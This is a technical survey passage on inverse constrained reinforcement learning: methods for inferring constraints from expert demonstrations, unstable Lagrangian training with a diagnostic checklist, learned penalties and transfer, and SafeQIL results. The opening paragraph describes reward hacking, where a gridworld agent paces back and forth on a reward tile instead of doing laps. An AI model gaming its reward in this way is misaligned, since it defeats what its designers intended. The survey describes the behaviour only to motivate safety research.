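Anwar and colleagues tested the algorithm on one small grid and two simulated robots. In LapGridWorld, an agent moves clockwise or anticlockwise around a rectangular track and earns a reward of 3 for each move onto a tile marked with a dollar. The designer wants it to do laps, but an agent trained on the reward alone steps back and forth at one dollar tile and earns more than the expert, who goes round clockwise. This is a simple case of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer did not intend. The demonstration was a single expert trajectory of 200 steps.

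The experiments used the half-cheetah and ant robots, with the wall at $x=-3$ that the benchmark later adopted. The half-cheetah had 10 expert trajectories of 1,000 steps, and the ant had 45 of 500 steps. The constraint network had 20 hidden units for the half-cheetah and two layers of 40 for the ant. Anwar and colleagues measured violations per time step and the reward a policy collected when episodes were set to end at the first violation.

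Anwar and colleagues compared their method with the adversarial baseline and a plain classifier trained with the standard cross-entropy loss, both of which the benchmark also includes. On all three tasks, their method and the adversarial baseline reached the expert's level, and the plain classifier did much worse. The adversarial constraint failed only when they transferred it to other robots.

The plain classifier may have failed because cross-entropy training assigns a cost to good behaviour even when the policy matches the expert. An optimal classifier trained this way gives each step the score $p_E/(p_E+p_\pi)$, where $p_E$ and $p_\pi$ are how often the expert and the policy take that step. If the policy copies the expert perfectly, every step scores 0.5. The forward step treats this as a cost of 0.5 per step, far above any small budget. The adversarial baseline adds the logarithm of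 the score to the reward, so a score of 0.5 subtracts 0.69 at every step, which does not change which policy is best when all episodes are equally long. The maximum entropy gradient avoids the problem because its two terms cancel at any score once the policy matches the expert, and the regulariser can then push the scores towards 1. Anwar and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also do not make clear whether they retrained the plain classifier as the policy changed, so too few rounds may have contributed to its poor results.

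Liu and colleagues later ran all three methods on both robots in their benchmark, with different results.

| Method | Half-cheetah: violation rate | Half-cheetah: feasible reward | Ant: violation rate | Ant: feasible reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy (MECL) | 40% | 3,020 | 0% | 8,550 |
| Adversarial (GACL) | 0% | 3,480 | 0% | 7,210 |
| Plain classifier (BC2L) | 47% | 870 | 0% | 12,000 |

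In the benchmark, the maximum entropy method crossed the wall in 40% of half-cheetah episodes, and the adversarial method never did. The benchmark counts episodes with a violation, whereas the 2021 experiments counted steps, which may partly explain why the results differ. It cannot explain the results for the ant, where no method violated the constraint and the plain classifier earned the most reward. The 2021 experiments show that the algorithm can work on robots with many inputs, but the benchmark did not reproduce their ranking of the three methods.

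### Random outcomes and causal entropy

Anwar and colleagues name three limits of their method. It assumes deterministic dynamics, it handles only hard constraints, and it needs a simulator, which is difficult to build for systems such as industrial plants. The first limit comes from the entropy in the model. When outcomes are random, the entropy of a whole trajectory has two sources, which *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) separates:

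$$\underbrace{\sum_t \gamma^t H(s_t \mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})}_{\text{randomness of the environment}} + \underbrace{\sum_t \gamma^t H(a_t \mid s_t)}_{\text{causal entropy}} .$$

$H$ is the entropy of one state or action given what came before. An agent controls only its actions, but it can increase the total entropy by choosing actions with unpredictable outcomes.

Suppose two actions earn the same reward. The first always leads to the same state, while the second leads to either of two states with equal probability. Maximising the entropy of trajectories gives each of the three possible trajectories a probability of one third, so the model takes the second action two thirds of the time. Maximising causal entropy gives each action a probability of one half. If the expert also chooses each action half the time, the model that maximises trajectory entropy takes the second action more often than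 the expert does, and the constraint update lowers that action's score even though the action is allowed.

McPherson and colleagues used causal entropy to infer constraints in 2021, but their method has to go through every possible constraint. Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to continuous states and actions. They describe each step by a list of non-negative features $f(s,a)$ and look for the policy that maximises reward plus causal entropy while matching the expert's average features. The learned cost is $c(s,a) = \lambda \cdot f(s,a)$, where $\lambda$ is now a list with one weight per feature. With the tolerance for mismatch at zero, as in all their experiments, the update is

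$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[f(\tau)]\big)\Big).$$

$f(\tau)$ is the discounted sum of features along a trajectory, and $\eta$ sets the size of each change. A feature's cost rises when the policy has more of it than the expert. A neural network produces the features and is trained on the same comparison between expert and policy.

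This changes the forward step. In the 2021 algorithm, $\lambda$ is a single number that changes while the policy trains. Here the weights are part of the constraint and stay fixed during policy training, so the policy simply maximises $r - \lambda\cdot f$ plus an entropy bonus. The value $Q$ of an action, with the best behaviour afterwards, is

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\cdot f(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big],$$

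where $V(s')$ is the value of the next state, including the bonus for later random choices. Random outcomes enter only through the ordinary average over $s'$, so an unpredictable action earns no bonus for being unpredictable. Baert and colleagues prove that the alternation converges when states and actions are finite in number and the policy trains faster than the weights change. The proof does not cover neural networks.

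The clearest test of the idea is a grid world in which the agent sometimes moves to a random neighbouring cell regardless of the action it chose. As these random moves became more frequent, the causal method lost a little reward and committed slightly more violations. Two methods based on ordinary entropy, including the one from 2021, did about as well at low levels of randomness but failed at higher ones, as the theory predicts.

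Baert and colleagues also report more reward and fewer violations than the earlier methods on the half-cheetah, walker and pendulum, and similar results on the ant. These robots have deterministic dynamics, so better handling of random outcomes cannot explain the gains. One possible reason is that they first train the feature network to compress and reconstruct expert and policy data. Without this pretraining, violations on the swimmer rose from 0.2% of steps to 22%. With pretraining but a tenth of the usual weight on the entropy bonus, they rose to 33%.

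The method still needs a simulator, and all the experiments use hard constraints. Baert and colleagues add that the results depend on the starting values and learning rates of the multipliers, so the trained policy may not obey even the learned constraint.

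## Why the alternating training becomes unstable and how to steady it

Anwar and colleagues' algorithm trains a policy, a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ and a constraint network. The right value for each depends on the current values of the other two, so progress on one can undo progress on another. Hugessen and colleagues formulate the problem as a three-player game and point out that the learned cost keeps changing during training while the reward stays fixed.

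### Three moving targets

Each policy update changes the data that the constraint network learns from. The policy maximises $r - \lambda c$, so changing $\lambda$ changes its objective and makes its estimates of long-term value out of date. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) describes these outdated estimates as a source of instability for robots trained with several multipliers.

A change in the constraint network disturbs both the policy and $\lambda$. Suppose $\lambda = 10$ and a forbidden step has a feasibility score of 0.5, so its cost is 0.5 and its penalty is 5. If a constraint update lowers the score to 0.1, the penalty jumps to 9, although neither the policy nor $\lambda$ has changed. The policy's measured cost also rises, so the next update raises $\lambda$ just after the penalty has nearly doubled.

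The policy and the network can also oscillate without $\lambda$ contributing. Once the policy stops entering a forbidden region, neither the expert's data nor the policy's data include that region, so no training data keeps its score low. Updates elsewhere may then raise the score, because a network's outputs at neighbouring points tend to change together. The region then counts as allowed again, and the policy returns to it.

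In *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav and colleagues saw cycles and divergence on a grid world when they trained the constraint against only the latest policy. They therefore train it against a mixture of all the policies found so far, giving more weight to those least like the expert. Equal weights slowed learning on two of their four small tasks. On one cart-and-pole task, all the variants did about equally well, so not every task needs the mixture.

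### A cycle in two variables

Two quantities are enough to produce a cycle. Let $x$ be the amount by which the policy's cost exceeds the budget, and $y$ the amount by which $\lambda$ exceeds the value at which it should settle. In the simplest model, the policy lowers $x$ in proportion to $y$, and $\lambda$ rises in proportion to $x$. These are gradient steps on the objective $x \cdot y$, which the policy minimises and the multiplier maximises. With simultaneous steps of 0.1,

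$$x \leftarrow x - 0.1\,y, \qquad y \leftarrow y + 0.1\,x .$$

The updates move away from the solution, $x = y = 0$. After each step, the squared distance from it is $(x-0.1y)^2 + (y+0.1x)^2 = 1.01\,(x^2+y^2)$, so the distance grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.01}$ per step and is about 1.64 times as large after 100 steps.

| Step | $x$ (cost above budget) | $y$ (excess of $\lambda$) | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
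| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Too many violations |
| 16 | −0.03 | 1.08 | On budget, but $\lambda$ is far too high |
| 32 | −1.17 | −0.06 | Far below budget, losing reward |
| 47 | −0.04 | −1.26 | On budget, but $\lambda$ is far too low |
| 63 | 1.37 | −0.01 | More violations than at the start |

The training becomes unstable because $\lambda$ responds with a delay. It adds up past violations, so it peaks just as the policy returns to the budget, and it keeps pushing the policy past that point. Smaller steps slow the growth of this cycle but don't stop it. For example, 200 steps of 0.05 still increase the distance by 28%. If the two updates take turns, each using the other's latest value, the cycle neither grows nor shrinks.

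This example is harsh because the policy has no best cost to settle at when $\lambda$ is fixed. Real tasks often have one, which damps the cycle if the policy has time to reach it. In the standard theory, the policy therefore learns quickly and the multiplier slowly. In ICRL, the constraint network should change even more slowly than the multiplier.

### Signs in the training curves

The table shows the first sign, in which violations rise and fall in waves and $\lambda$ peaks after they do. Shrinking waves are normal, but if their height stays constant or grows, the run is not converging and the quality of the final policy depends on when training happens to stop.

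A multiplier that keeps growing has a different cause, usually a budget that the policy cannot meet. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) attributes unstable training in groups of simulated robots to a budget of zero. Changing the multiplier's learning rate did not solve the problem. A rate of 0.1 gave an unsafe policy, while 0.2 and 0.3 gave unstable training and much worse task performance. The constraints in that paper were known, but a learned constraint can also become impossible to satisfy partway through training, even if the true constraint can be satisfied.

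When reward collapses and there are almost no violations, the penalty is probably too strong. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated ant with a speed limit and a cost budget of 25. A fixed multiplier chosen for that budget kept the cost at 0.5, but the average reward was −2,602. A multiplier adjusted during training gave a reward of 3,332 with a cost of 18.6. The fixed multiplier's results varied enormously between runs, and some were much better than the average.

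A constraint network that forbids everything produces similar curves, and it would look perfect if judged only by its violation rate. Anwar and colleagues saw this when they transferred constraints learned on the ant to two other robots. The new robots committed no violations under the constraints from the adversarial method and the plain classifier, but they earned less reward than robots that ignored the constraint. They conclude that both constraints forbade too much.

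### Importance weights and early stopping

When Anwar and colleagues make several constraint updates without retraining the policy, the recorded trajectories come from a policy trained under an older network, with weights $\bar\theta$, while the gradient calls for trajectories from a policy trained under the current one. Importance weights correct for the difference. In the maximum entropy model, the new probability of a trajectory divided by the old one is

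$$\frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{p_{\bar\theta}(\tau)} = \frac{\phi_\theta(\tau)}{\phi_{\bar\theta}(\tau)}\cdot\frac{Z_{\bar\theta}}{Z_\theta}.$$

The reward cancels out, so the correction needs only the network's scores. The algorithm applies it one step at a time, multiplying each step's contribution to the policy term by

$$\omega(s,a) = \frac{\phi_\theta(s,a)}{\phi_{\bar\theta}(s,a)} .$$

A step whose score has fallen from 0.8 to 0.4 counts half as much, because a retrained policy should take it about half as often. Without this weighting, ten updates in a row would each push the score down at full strength.

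The weight for a single step is an approximation. It assumes that $Z$ has hardly changed and that the steps of a trajectory are independent, although a robot's position at one step largely determines its position at the next. The exact weight for a trajectory, $w(\tau)$, is proportional to the product of its step weights. This product is very unstable because small changes compound over a long episode, so any trajectory whose scores fell less than the others' will dominate the average.

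The algorithm therefore stops updating the network, and retrains the policy, once the old and new policies differ too much. It measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(p/q)$ under $p$ and is zero only if the distributions $p$ and $q$ are the same. Let $w(\tau)$ be the product of the step weights and $\bar w$ its average over the old policy's trajectories. The divergences in the two directions are then

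$$D(\pi_{\bar\theta}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = \log \bar w - \mathbb{E}[\log w], \qquad D(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\bar\theta}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[w \log w]}{\bar w} - \log \bar w .$$

Anwar and colleagues replace these formulas with upper bounds, which they limit to 10 for the first direction and 2.5 for the second. The second bound is sound, but the first, $2\log\bar w$, appears to be a mistake, because its derivation uses the same symbol for the ratio of new to old scores and for the inverse of that ratio. If half the trajectories have a weight of 1 and half a weight of 0.5, the true divergence is 0.06, but the supposed upper bound is −0.58. This bound exceeds its limit of 10 only if the average weight exceeds 148, which is unlikely when most updates lower the scores of the policy's trajectories. Anyone reimplementing the method can compute the exact formulas from the same numbers.

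Anwar and colleagues tested the two safeguards on the half-cheetah task by switching off the weights, the early stopping or both, and by varying the number of constraint updates per round. After running five random seeds, they concluded that both safeguards were important to the method's success. This is a good reason to use both, but the results are training curves for a single robot, so they do not show how much either would help elsewhere. If the code follows the published formulas, the benefit of early stopping probably came from the second limit.

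### Replacing the multiplier with a fixed penalty

Gaurav and colleagues avoid a moving multiplier by using the penalty method. To minimise $f(z)$ subject to $g(z) \le 0$, the method first changes $z$ to reduce $g$ until the constraint holds. It then minimises

$$f(z) + \kappa \max\big(0,\, g(z)\big),$$

where $\kappa$ is a fixed weight. The function $\max(0,\cdot)$, known as a ReLU, is zero while the constraint holds and grows in proportion to any violation. The penalty therefore disappears as soon as the violation does, whereas $\lambda$ is still high at that point.

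They use different halves of the method for the two parts of the problem. For the policy, they set $\kappa = 0$ and rely on the first step: if the cost is over budget, they reduce it, and then they make an ordinary PPO update for the reward. That update can push the policy over budget again, so the constraint holds only approximately. For the constraint network, they skip the first step and minimise

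$$-J_c(\pi_{\text{mix}}) + \kappa \max\big(0,\; J_c(\pi_E) - \varepsilon\big)$$

with a moderate or large $\kappa$. This raises the cost of the mixture of learned policies, $\pi_{\text{mix}}$, and applies a penalty only if the cost of the expert's behaviour, $\pi_E$, exceeds the budget. If $\kappa$ is too small, the network may raise the cost of everything, including what the expert did.

They compared the penalty method with Lagrangian updates only for the constraint network, on one 7-by-7 grid world. The multiplier here weights the expert's cost, so it is not the $\lambda$ used in policy training. It oscillated in the one run they plotted. With Lagrangian updates, the share of expert demonstrations that satisfied the learned constraint started high and then fell, which did not happen with the penalty method. The Lagrangian version still found a noisy but reasonable constraint.

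The experiment supports using a fixed penalty in the constraint update, but it provides little evidence about policy training on robots. Gaurav and colleagues went back to PPO-Lagrange for the ant and half-cheetah to save time. The low constraint errors they report on those robots therefore come from combining a fixed penalty in the constraint update with a moving multiplier in policy training.

### Damping the multiplier

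Research on reinforcement learning with known costs offers several ways to reduce the swings in $\lambda$ without removing it. The augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty on the square of the violation, which acts immediately while $\lambda$ is still adjusting. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to counter delay and overshoot. In the two-variable example, adding $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2$ to the objective changes the first update to $x \leftarrow x - 0.1(y + x)$. After 100 steps, the distance from the solution is about 1% of its starting value, whereas without the penalty it grew by 64%.

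*Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya, 2026) applies the same idea to constraints that no policy can satisfy. Its method steers the policy towards the closest version of the problem that has a solution. This would suit a learned constraint that has become too strict, but the demonstration is a toy driving task with constraints specified in advance.

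A proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller sets $\lambda$ from the current violation, the accumulated violation and the latest change in cost, while the ordinary update uses only the accumulated violation. Spoor and colleagues compared the two on eight tasks with ten seeds each, and neither was consistently better. With a budget of 25, the PID version earned more reward at a lower cost on the half-cheetah, but on the walker its cost was 29.8, against 22.6 for the ordinary update. They tried only one set of PID weights, with the weight on the latest change set to zero. Setting that weight to zero may also be right for ICRL, because a constraint update can change the measured cost abruptly even when the policy has not changed.

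A large $\lambda$ also makes the policy's gradient large. One remedy is to divide the objective by $1+\lambda$, as in an existing PID method that *CSPO* (2026) describes. This doesn't change the best policy for a given $\lambda$, but it stops a rising $\lambda$ from causing ever larger updates.

There is much less evidence from constraints learned from demonstrations. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, use a multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the policy close to the expert's actions, without learning a cost. They argue that $\lambda$ oscillates more if the reward part of the objective favours random actions while the constraint part requires exact copying, so they include an entropy term in both. Their version of the algorithm handles only discrete actions.

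*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* learns a constraint without the multiplier. At each step, a reference controller proposes an action, and a filter picks the nearest action that keeps the system within the learned constraint. In four small simulated systems, its safety filters did about as well as filters trained on the true safety labels. The method needs the equations of motion and a suitable reference controller, which many ICRL problems lack. Hugessen and colleagues also drop the multiplier. They add separate value estimates for reward and cost, a squared penalty on the expert's cost, and periodic resets of part of the policy's networks.

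### Diagnosing an unstable run

Changing several settings at once makes it hard to tell which one was at fault. These checks separate the possible causes, starting with policy training:

1. Plot violations, reward, $\lambda$ and the network's average score on expert steps against the same time axis, and mark each constraint update. Jumps at the marks point to the constraint network. Smooth waves between them point to $\lambda$.
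2. If the true constraint is known, train a policy under it with the same settings. If this also fails, fix the policy training before looking at the inference.
3. Freeze the constraint network and continue training the policy and $\lambda$. If the waves persist, lower the multiplier's learning rate, give the policy more training between multiplier updates, or add a squared penalty. If they stop, make fewer or smaller constraint updates.
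4. If $\lambda$ keeps growing with the network frozen, calculate the cost of the expert's trajectories under that network. If it is above the budget, the network is too strict or the budget is too small. If it is below, an acceptable policy probably exists and the policy training has not found it.
5. If reward is low and violations are rare, look at the scores of expert steps. Low scores mean that the network forbids too much, so strengthen the regulariser. If the scores are high, suspect $\lambda$: OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a software library, warns that a high starting value or learning rate can cause low reward, while low values can allow violations.
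6. Record the importance weights and both KL divergences at every constraint update. If a limit stops training after one or two updates, lower the network's learning rate. If neither limit ever has any effect, check the formulas and tighten the limits.
7. Score trajectories from earlier policies with the current network. If it now allows violations that it used to forbid, include those older trajectories in the constraint update.

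## Using a learned penalty in place of a constrained policy problem

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ contributes to the oscillation in alternating training. Hugessen and colleagues argue that a method with a learned cost doesn't need it, because the constraint network that changes the cost can also learn how heavily to weigh it against the reward. Without $\lambda$, the problem becomes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with one part of the reward known in advance.

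### Absorbing the multiplier into the cost

The argument starts from a three-player game that Kim and colleagues formulated in 2023. They look for a policy that earns at least the expert's reward and costs no more than the expert's behaviour under any cost function in a set of candidates $\mathcal{F}$. Written with a multiplier, the problem is

$$\max_{c\in\mathcal{F}}\;\max_{\lambda>0}\;\min_{\pi}\;\big[J_r(\pi_E)-J_r(\pi)\big]+\lambda\big[J_c(\pi)-J_c(\pi_E)\big].$$

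The three players are the cost function, the multiplier and the policy. The policy lowers the objective by increasing reward and reducing cost, while the other two raise it by penalising behaviour of the policy that the expert does not show. The expert's cost, $J_c(\pi_E)$, is the budget.

In this expression, $\lambda$ and $c$ appear only as the product $\lambda c$. Suppose a simulated robot gains 3 extra units of reward for each step beyond a wall. Each such step is worth $3 - 5\times 1 = -2$ with a cost of 1 and a multiplier of 5, and the same with a cost of 5 and a multiplier of 1, so the policy optimization problem is identical in both cases.

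This works for every cost if $\mathcal{F}$ is a convex cone, which for this purpose means that any positive multiple of an allowed cost is also allowed. The proof has two halves. Fixing $\lambda$ at 1 cannot raise the maximum, because 1 was already one of the options. It cannot lower the maximum either, because for any pair of $c$ and $\lambda$ the set also contains the single cost $\lambda c$. The game therefore has the same value as

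$$\max_{c\in\mathcal{F}}\;\min_{\pi}\;J_{r-c}(\pi_E)-J_{r-c}(\pi),$$

where $J_{r-c}$ is the expected total of $r-c$. This is inverse reinforcement learning for the unknown reward $r-c$. Hugessen and colleagues also prove that the solutions carry over if rewards and costs are weighted sums of the same fixed features.

A sigmoid output breaks the condition because it limits the cost to between 0 and 1, while the robot at the wall requires a cost of 5. With a cost of 1 and no multiplier, each step beyond the wall is still worth $+2$, so the robot keeps crossing. The sigmoid networks of earlier methods therefore need $\lambda$. The adversarial baseline, GACL, avoids this limit because its penalty, $-\log\phi$, can be any positive number.

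Without the upper limit, Kim and colleagues' guarantees on reward and safety no longer apply, because they require a bounded set of costs and a cone is unbounded. Hugessen and colleagues reply that these guarantees often don't cover methods with deep networks anyway. The reduction also does not remove every source of oscillation, because the cost of a forbidden place now rises for as long as the policy goes there, much as $\lambda$ did before.

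### Three techniques for steadier training

The simplest version, IRL-Base, gives the network a linear output and clips it to the range from 0 to 20. It also rescales the rewards so that a penalty of 20 should outweigh them. When the linear output falls outside this range, small changes in the weights don't change the clipped value, so the network may stop learning there.

The first technique replaces clipping with a leaky ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero. Doubling its input doubles its output, so it respects the cone condition. An L2 penalty, which is a penalty on squared values, then keeps the cost of the expert's steps small. The constraint update minimises

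$$\mathbb{E}_{E}[c]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c]+0.1\,\mathbb{E}_{E}[c^2],$$

where the subscripts stand for the expert's data and the policy's. (The paper's formula for the combined loss has the first two signs reversed, but its pseudocode has them as here.)

The penalty applies only to expert data, whereas Anwar and colleagues' regulariser also applies to the policy's data. If the policy spends 12% of its steps in a place and the expert spends 10%, a cost of 1 for that place minimises the formula. At 20% against 10%, the minimising cost is 5. If the expert never goes there, no finite cost minimises the formula, so the cost grows until the policy leaves. Small differences in behaviour therefore lead to mild costs, but the network can still forbid places the expert never visits.

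The second technique, used by Hugessen and colleagues, trains separate critics for reward and cost. A critic is a network that estimates the long-term value of an action. A single critic for $r-c$ becomes out of date at every constraint update, although the reward has not changed. With two critics, the policy maximises the difference $Q_r-Q_c$. In the versions with separate critics, the policy first trains for 500,000 steps without the cost critic.

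The third technique periodically resets the last layer of some networks. Networks that have trained for a long time can lose the ability to adapt, and a policy that first learned to ignore the constraint may be slow to change. Hugessen and colleagues reset the cost critic but not the reward critic when they combine resets with separate critics, because the reward function is fixed.

### Results on the five robot tasks

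Hugessen and colleagues tested the approach on the benchmark's five MuJoCo tasks, with five random seeds and 5 million simulator steps per run. They tuned only the constraint network's learning rate for each task, trying two values. They compared IRL-Base and IRL-Plus, the version with all three techniques, with the maximum entropy baseline (MECL) and GACL.

They summarised the final scores across tasks in four ways: the mean, the median, the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores) and the optimality gap (the average shortfall from a target score). IRL-Plus collected significantly more feasible reward than MECL by all four statistics and had a significantly lower violation rate by three. IRL-Base also had a significantly lower violation rate than MECL by three statistics, but its reward was not always significantly higher. IRL-Plus was significantly better than GACL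 on nearly every measure except the median.

Most of the improvement over IRL-Base came from a step that replaced clipping with the L2 penalty, introduced the leaky ReLU and dropped the reward rescaling, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain is due to the penalty. This step raised feasible reward significantly by three of the four statistics, most of all on the walker, with a small and non-significant rise in violations. Adding separate critics or resets alone did not help, but adding both gave a slight further improvement, mainly on the pendulum and half-cheetah.

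The results for individual tasks are less clear. On three of the five tasks, at least one version earned more feasible reward than MECL, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. On the other two, the intervals overlapped.

The comparison is also confounded, as Hugessen and colleagues acknowledge, because the new method trained its policies with SAC while MECL used PPO. They tried to build the multiplier method on SAC too, but none of six combinations of learning rates worked consistently across the tasks. The multiplier may make SAC hard to train, or their version may have lacked something. Kim and colleagues got a similar method to work with SAC, but they alternated between learning the cost and directly copying the expert's actions. The experiments therefore show that a learned penalty can compete with a constrained policy problem, but they don't establish that removing $\lambda$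 caused the improvement.

### How many samples each approach needs

Yue and colleagues call the simplified approach inverse reward correction. It looks for a correction $\Delta r$ such that the expert's policy is optimal for the reward $r+\Delta r$. The correction plays the role of $-\lambda c$.

They compare how many samples are enough to estimate the set of valid corrections, or of valid cost functions, to within an error of $\xi$. The analysis covers problems with $S$ states and $A$ actions, in which the learner samples every pair equally often. Leaving out logarithms and constants that depend on the problem, the upper bounds are

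$$n_{\text{correction}}\lesssim\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\xi^2},\qquad n_{\text{cost}}\lesssim\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^6\,\xi^2}.$$

The second is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is about 11 for a discount factor of 0.7 and 10,000 for 0.99. The extra samples go into estimating whether each action would earn more than the expert's choice, which determines whether the cost function must rule it out. Both formulas give a sufficient number of samples, but fewer might also be enough, so the factor of 10,000 does not predict how many more samples a real robot would need. In four grid worlds, the correction converged faster than the cost function, as the theory suggests.

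Better exploration can reduce the number of samples needed to learn a cost function. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Li and Liu (2024) consider a learner that cannot start the simulator in a state of its choice and has to travel to that state instead. They derive an upper bound on the error in the estimated cost of each state and action, and this bound shrinks as visits accumulate. Their first algorithm, BEAR, uses the bound as a reward, so the agent goes where the cost is most uncertain.

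Their second algorithm, PCSE, explores only with policies that could still turn out to be optimal, meaning those with an estimated cost close to the allowed level and a reward close to the best estimate. This avoids visits to states that no good policy would use. In four grid worlds, PCSE needed the fewest samples of six strategies, including random and maximum entropy exploration, and its final performance was similar to the others'. It also learned constraints in a maze with continuous states, although the proofs cover only finite problems.

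The method requires that the agent can observe what the expert would do in every state the agent visits. A fixed set of recordings cannot provide this for states the expert never reached.

### Whether the penalty still works in a new environment

Hugessen and colleagues claim that the simplification does not reduce transferability. The learned penalty equals the cost from a multiplier method up to a constant factor, so one can treat it as a cost in a new task and find a new multiplier. Yue and colleagues object that a reward correction, like the penalty in the earlier example of two paths, may no longer keep a policy safe when the reward or the dynamics change.

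Their example is a grid with two columns and five rows. The agent starts at the bottom of the left column and earns 10 for reaching the top of that column. The middle cell of the column is forbidden, so the expert detours through the right column. With $\gamma=0.7$, a correction of $-3$ for entering the forbidden cell is enough to reproduce the detour. In the new environment, the goal is worth 20. The table shows the value of each route from the cell just before the forbidden one. The last row, which adds a multiplier of 2, is not part of their example.

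| Situation | Straight on | Detour | Preferred route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal worth 10, no correction | 4.90 | 2.40 | Straight on (unsafe) |
| Goal worth 10, correction −3 | 1.90 | 2.40 | Detour |
| Goal worth 20, correction −3 | 6.80 | 4.80 | Straight on (unsafe) |
| Goal worth 20, correction −3 × 2 | 3.80 | 4.80 | Detour |

Yue and colleagues also make some moves random in the new environment, which lowers the value of the detour to 4.05. The agent would choose the forbidden cell even without the randomness.

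The last row shows why the two claims are compatible. Yue and colleagues assume that the correction keeps its old size, while Hugessen and colleagues assume that someone solves a constrained problem in the new environment and adjusts the multiplier. Rescaling therefore resolves the objection in this example, but it brings back the multiplier that the method was meant to avoid, along with its training problems.

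The constrained problem also requires a budget, which inverse reinforcement learning does not supply. The budget could be close to zero if permitted steps had a cost of exactly zero. But suppose the network assigns 0.01 to each permitted step and 3 to each forbidden one. An episode of 1,000 permitted steps then costs 10. No policy can meet a budget below 10 over an episode of this length, while a budget of 20 leaves room for three forbidden steps. The L2 penalty keeps costs low on the expert's old route, but a new task may require a different route.

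Hard and soft constraints also differ. Yue and colleagues prove that under a hard constraint, where the budget is zero, a cost function learned by ICRL still blocks a forbidden action in the new environment if the action violates the constraint in both environments. With a zero budget, any positive cost rules the action out, however high the reward. Constraint networks cannot meet a budget of exactly zero, so this guarantee does not carry over directly to continuous control.

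With a positive budget, the size of the cost matters again. Suppose entering a cell truly costs 1 and the budget is 0.8. A learned cost of 0.85 is enough to forbid the cell. But if the move succeeds only 90% of the time in a new environment, the expected learned cost falls to 0.765, so the learned cost permits the move even though its true expected cost of 0.9 exceeds the budget.

Even so, a cost with a budget is more robust to changes in reward. In one grid world with a soft constraint, Yue and colleagues raised the reward at the goal from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.2. The correction stopped being safe at 1.6, while the cost function remained safe throughout.

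They also tested both approaches on the half-cheetah, with three seeds, in the original environment and in a new one that multiplied the reward by 1.1 and added noise to the observations. The policy learned faster with the reward correction in the original environment, but the correction led to violations in the new one, where the cost function transferred better. This is probably because inverse reinforcement learning stops raising the penalty once the policy behaves like the expert, which leaves little margin for a higher reward. However, the experiment does not test the kind of transfer that Hugessen and colleagues propose, because it used IRL-Base without the three techniques and a reward correction has no multiplier to adjust.

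A similar issue arises with demonstrations from several tasks. Kim and colleagues learn one shared cost but give each task its own multiplier. They point out that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on the pooled data is therefore not enough, since a single penalty can absorb only one multiplier.

### SafeQIL: safety inside the value estimates

SafeQIL, the 2026 algorithm of Papadopoulos and Vouros, goes further and learns neither a multiplier nor a reusable cost. It trains a classifier to estimate the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state belongs to the demonstrations. Each step then counts as

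$$R=\phi(s)\,r(s,a)+\big(1-\phi(s)\big)\log\phi(s).$$

For a task reward of 1, this gives 0.89 at $\phi=0.9$, 0.15 at $\phi=0.5$ and $-1.97$ at $\phi=0.1$. The critic adds up these values over time, so an action in an unfamiliar state can still score well if it leads back to familiar ones. Papadopoulos and Vouros want this ability to recover because the 2021 algorithm multiplies scores, so one bad step gives the whole trajectory a low score.

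A second component limits how highly the critic values unfamiliar states. For each such state, the algorithm finds the most similar demonstrated state and penalises the critic if its estimate exceeds the value of the expert's action there. (The printed formula selects the least similar state, the one with the lowest cosine similarity, so the intended measure is probably cosine distance.) The rest is standard SAC, with an extra term that trains the critic on the demonstrations.

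Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks with safety costs. They recorded 40 demonstrations per task by a person using a keyboard and trained each method with three seeds. SAC-GAIL is an imitation method that ignores the task reward. Each entry gives the average reward followed by the average safety cost.

| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | SAC-GAIL | SAC without constraint | Human |
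|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among obstacles | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 7.2 / 45 | 27.5 / 49 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle within boundaries | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 11.9 / 34 | 58.8 / 392 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons with a car | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 0.1 / 98 | 19.5 / 299 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object with a car | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 0.8 / 88 | 1.5 / 245 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% to 93% compared with unconstrained SAC. It also had a lower cost than the 2021 algorithm on every task, under both of that algorithm's tested settings. VICRL was safer on three tasks, but it lost far more reward on the two car tasks. SafeQIL's reward was also negative on those two tasks, and the human demonstrator earned more reward on three of the four tasks with no cost. The average cost on the button task is uncertain because the standard deviation (73) was larger than the average.

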